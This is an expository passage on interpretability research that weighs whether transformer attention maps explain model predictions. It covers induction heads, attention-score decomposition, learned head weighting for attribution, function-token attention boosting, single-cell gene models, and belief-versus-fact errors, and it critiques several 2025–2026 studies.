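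Some induction heads show a similar gap between where they attend and what they pass on. Olsson and colleagues tested three heads in a model with 13 billion parameters. The attention score in the table measures how well a head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. The copying score measures how much the head's output raises the model's score for that token as the next one.

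| What the head does on ordinary text | Attention score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats earlier wording | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Finds matching words in translations | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Finds earlier examples of a pattern | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The translation head attends where an induction head should but raises the token's score much less. Olsson and colleagues suspect that later layers have to process the head's output before it affects the prediction.

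The weights also do not show why a head attends where it does. At the second "Mrs", the induction head attends to "Dursley" because an earlier head recorded "Mrs" at that position, but the induction head's own attention map does not show this. In the name task, the name movers' attention depends on what the S-inhibition heads send to their queries. When Wang and colleagues replaced that signal, attention shifted from "Mary" to the first "John". The signal contains both the repeated name and its position, and the position had the greater effect.

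One can locate such causes by splitting up the attention score. Suppose the hidden state at the attending position is a sum of parts $u_a$, and the one at the attended position is a sum of parts $v_b$. Leaving out the biases and the normalisation, the score is also a sum:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_a \sum_b u_a W_Q W_K^\top v_b^\top$$

Each term shows how much one pair of parts raises or lowers the score. For example, the general content of the sentence might give "Mary" and "John" a score of 2 each, while the record of the repeated name subtracts 2 from the score of "John". If these are the only two candidates, "Mary" gets a weight of 0.88. Without the record, both would get 0.5.

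Circuit tracing, a method Anthropic published in 2025, follows features (recognisable pieces of information in the hidden states) from the input to the answer. It holds the attention patterns fixed, so it can trace what information moved between positions but not why a head attended where it did. Anthropic's later work addresses this by attributing the attention scores themselves to features.

The cause of a prediction may lie in earlier attention heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) studied heads that match the current context to earlier ones in artificial sequences with hidden rules. Removing these heads made both the induction heads' attention and the model's predictions less accurate. Removing the same number of other heads had a much smaller effect.

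### Learning how much each head counts

Since heads with similar maps can have different effects, averaging them all is a poor way to find out which parts of a text an answer depended on. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) instead learns how much each head should count. Its method, AT2, tries to predict how much the answer would change if one removed a source, such as a sentence of a document or an earlier step of the model's written reasoning. With $a_h(s)$ as the attention that head $h$ gives to source $s$ while the model writes the answer, the prediction has the form

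$$\hat{\Delta}(s) = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_h(s)$$

The method learns the coefficients $\theta_h$ from examples in which researchers removed sources and measured the effect. For a new answer, it then needs only the attention weights.

Suppose one head gives source A a weight of 0.6 and source B a weight of 0.1, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.7. Averaged across the two heads, both sources get 0.4. But suppose the results of removing sources justify a coefficient of 5 for the first head and 0.5 for the second. The weighted sum is then 3.1 for source A and 0.85 for source B.

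*Learning to Attribute with Attention* reports that the scores are about as good as those of earlier methods that need much more computation. This is good evidence that attention weights contain information about what an answer depends on, because the scores are judged against the measured effect of removing text. But a reader cannot get this information from a single heatmap, because someone has to test the heads first.

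The formula cannot represent a head that counts in favour of one source and against another, because attention weights are never negative and each head's coefficient is the same for all sources.

### Raising attention to function words

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested whether language models improve when they attend more to articles, prepositions and punctuation. They suspected that these tokens help models carry information over distances of up to about 100 tokens. They added a positive number to the attention scores of these tokens in every head of four small language models.

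At the strongest setting, attention to these words at a distance of five tokens rose by 16 per cent in OPT-1.3B and by 24 per cent in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. GPT-2 and the smaller Llama model showed no significant benefit. OPT-1.3B improved slightly at short distances and got slightly worse at long ones. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model got worse. Dangal and Shakya conclude that attention averaged over heads mostly describes a model's behaviour and does not control it.

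This conclusion is stronger than the experiment allows. The two Llama models had only two runs each, and Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, although many of the cases that showed no benefit were at 40 to 90 tokens. The rise is also oddly small. Adding 2 to a score multiplies the weight by 7.4 relative to unchanged tokens, so a head that gave function words a tenth of its attention would now give them 45 per cent. The paper also doesn't make clear what got better or worse. It reports the effects in percentage points of "degradation", which it defines as the fall in attention with distance, not a loss of accuracy.

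Dangal and Shakya's other main argument does not work as stated. In a test with four invented names, the model had to rank the right one above the others. With the relevant fact 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0 per cent of trials and the smaller Llama model in 58.5 per cent. Dangal and Shakya call this the opposite of what one would expect from the fall in attention. But attention falls more slowly with distance in OPT-1.3B, so one would expect it to do better if attention mattered.

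The more convincing result is that both models did better at 80 tokens than at 10, even though attention falls with distance. However, the competing facts were also farther apart in the longer texts, which may have made them easier to distinguish.

### Attention between genes

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested attention maps in single-cell biology, where researchers use them to make discoveries. Geneformer and scGPT are Transformers that process gene activity in a cell, with genes in place of words. Some biologists interpret high attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other.

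If attention reflects how genes affect one another, it should help predict which genes change when an experiment silences a particular gene. Kendiukhov tested this for 280 silenced genes in a line of human blood cancer cells, using AUROC, the probability that a gene that changed gets a higher score than one that did not. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Basis for the prediction | AUROC |
|---|---|
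| Attention in layer 13 of Geneformer | 0.704 |
| Correlation between the two genes' activity | 0.703 |
| How much a gene's activity varies in general | 0.881 |
| Three such general properties together | 0.895 |

Adding attention to the three general properties lowered the result by 0.0004. In another cell type, attention clearly beat correlation (0.748 against 0.658), but a gene's general variability again did better than both.

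Kendiukhov also removed up to 50 of the 324 heads, choosing those that best matched known regulatory links, and found no significant difference. Replacing the attention patterns of the top heads with uniform ones made no significant difference either. Some of these tests may have been unable to show an effect. The unchanged model's score, 0.704, is the score of the attention in layer 13. If Kendiukhov scored the altered models in the same way, changes to later layers could not affect the result, which would explain why removing all the heads of layer 14 gave exactly the same score.

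The comparison with general gene properties is a good reason not to treat these maps as maps of gene regulation. It is weaker evidence about whether attention explains the models' own outputs, because a map that accurately reflected a model would also fail Kendiukhov's test if the model had not learned the biology. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) reports that recent benchmarks suggest such models do not consistently beat simpler methods at predicting the effects of changing a gene.

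### Attention to a false claim

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, compared attention during right and wrong answers, then intervened to test whether the difference affected the answers. They told ten language models "I believe that X" and asked "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, but models often answer no when X is false, because they evaluate whether X is true instead of whether the user believes it.

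When X was false, all ten models gave the claim a larger share of their attention before wrong answers than before right ones. Claim length could produce this difference, because the share is a sum over all the words of the claim and longer claims might be harder. If each token gets 0.1 per cent of the attention, a claim of 20 tokens gets 2 per cent and one of 40 tokens gets 4 per cent. Nguyen and Salim therefore used a linear regression to control for claim length. In the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, the difference shrank from 2.2 to 1.5 percentage points. It remained significant in the same nine models as before the adjustment, so length alone does not explain it.

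Lowering the attention scores from the answer to the claim in every head raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 73.9 to 82.4 per cent. When the question was whether X is true, accuracy fell by only about one point, so the model had not simply become more likely to answer yes. This is causal evidence that attention to the claim contributed to the model's mistakes.

None of the other nine models clearly improved. Two had little room to improve because they were already right more than 97 per cent of the time, but three versions of Qwen 3.5 started between 57 and 65 per cent and changed by less than one percentage point. The models were capable of better answers, since telling them not to check facts raised average accuracy on false claims from 48.3 to 80.7 per cent for phrases such as "I believe" and "I think".

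The attention difference in the Qwen models may be a side effect of checking the fact, not its cause. But the intervention weakened only the answer's direct attention to the claim. The other words of the prompt could still attend to the claim, so their hidden states may have carried its content to the answer.
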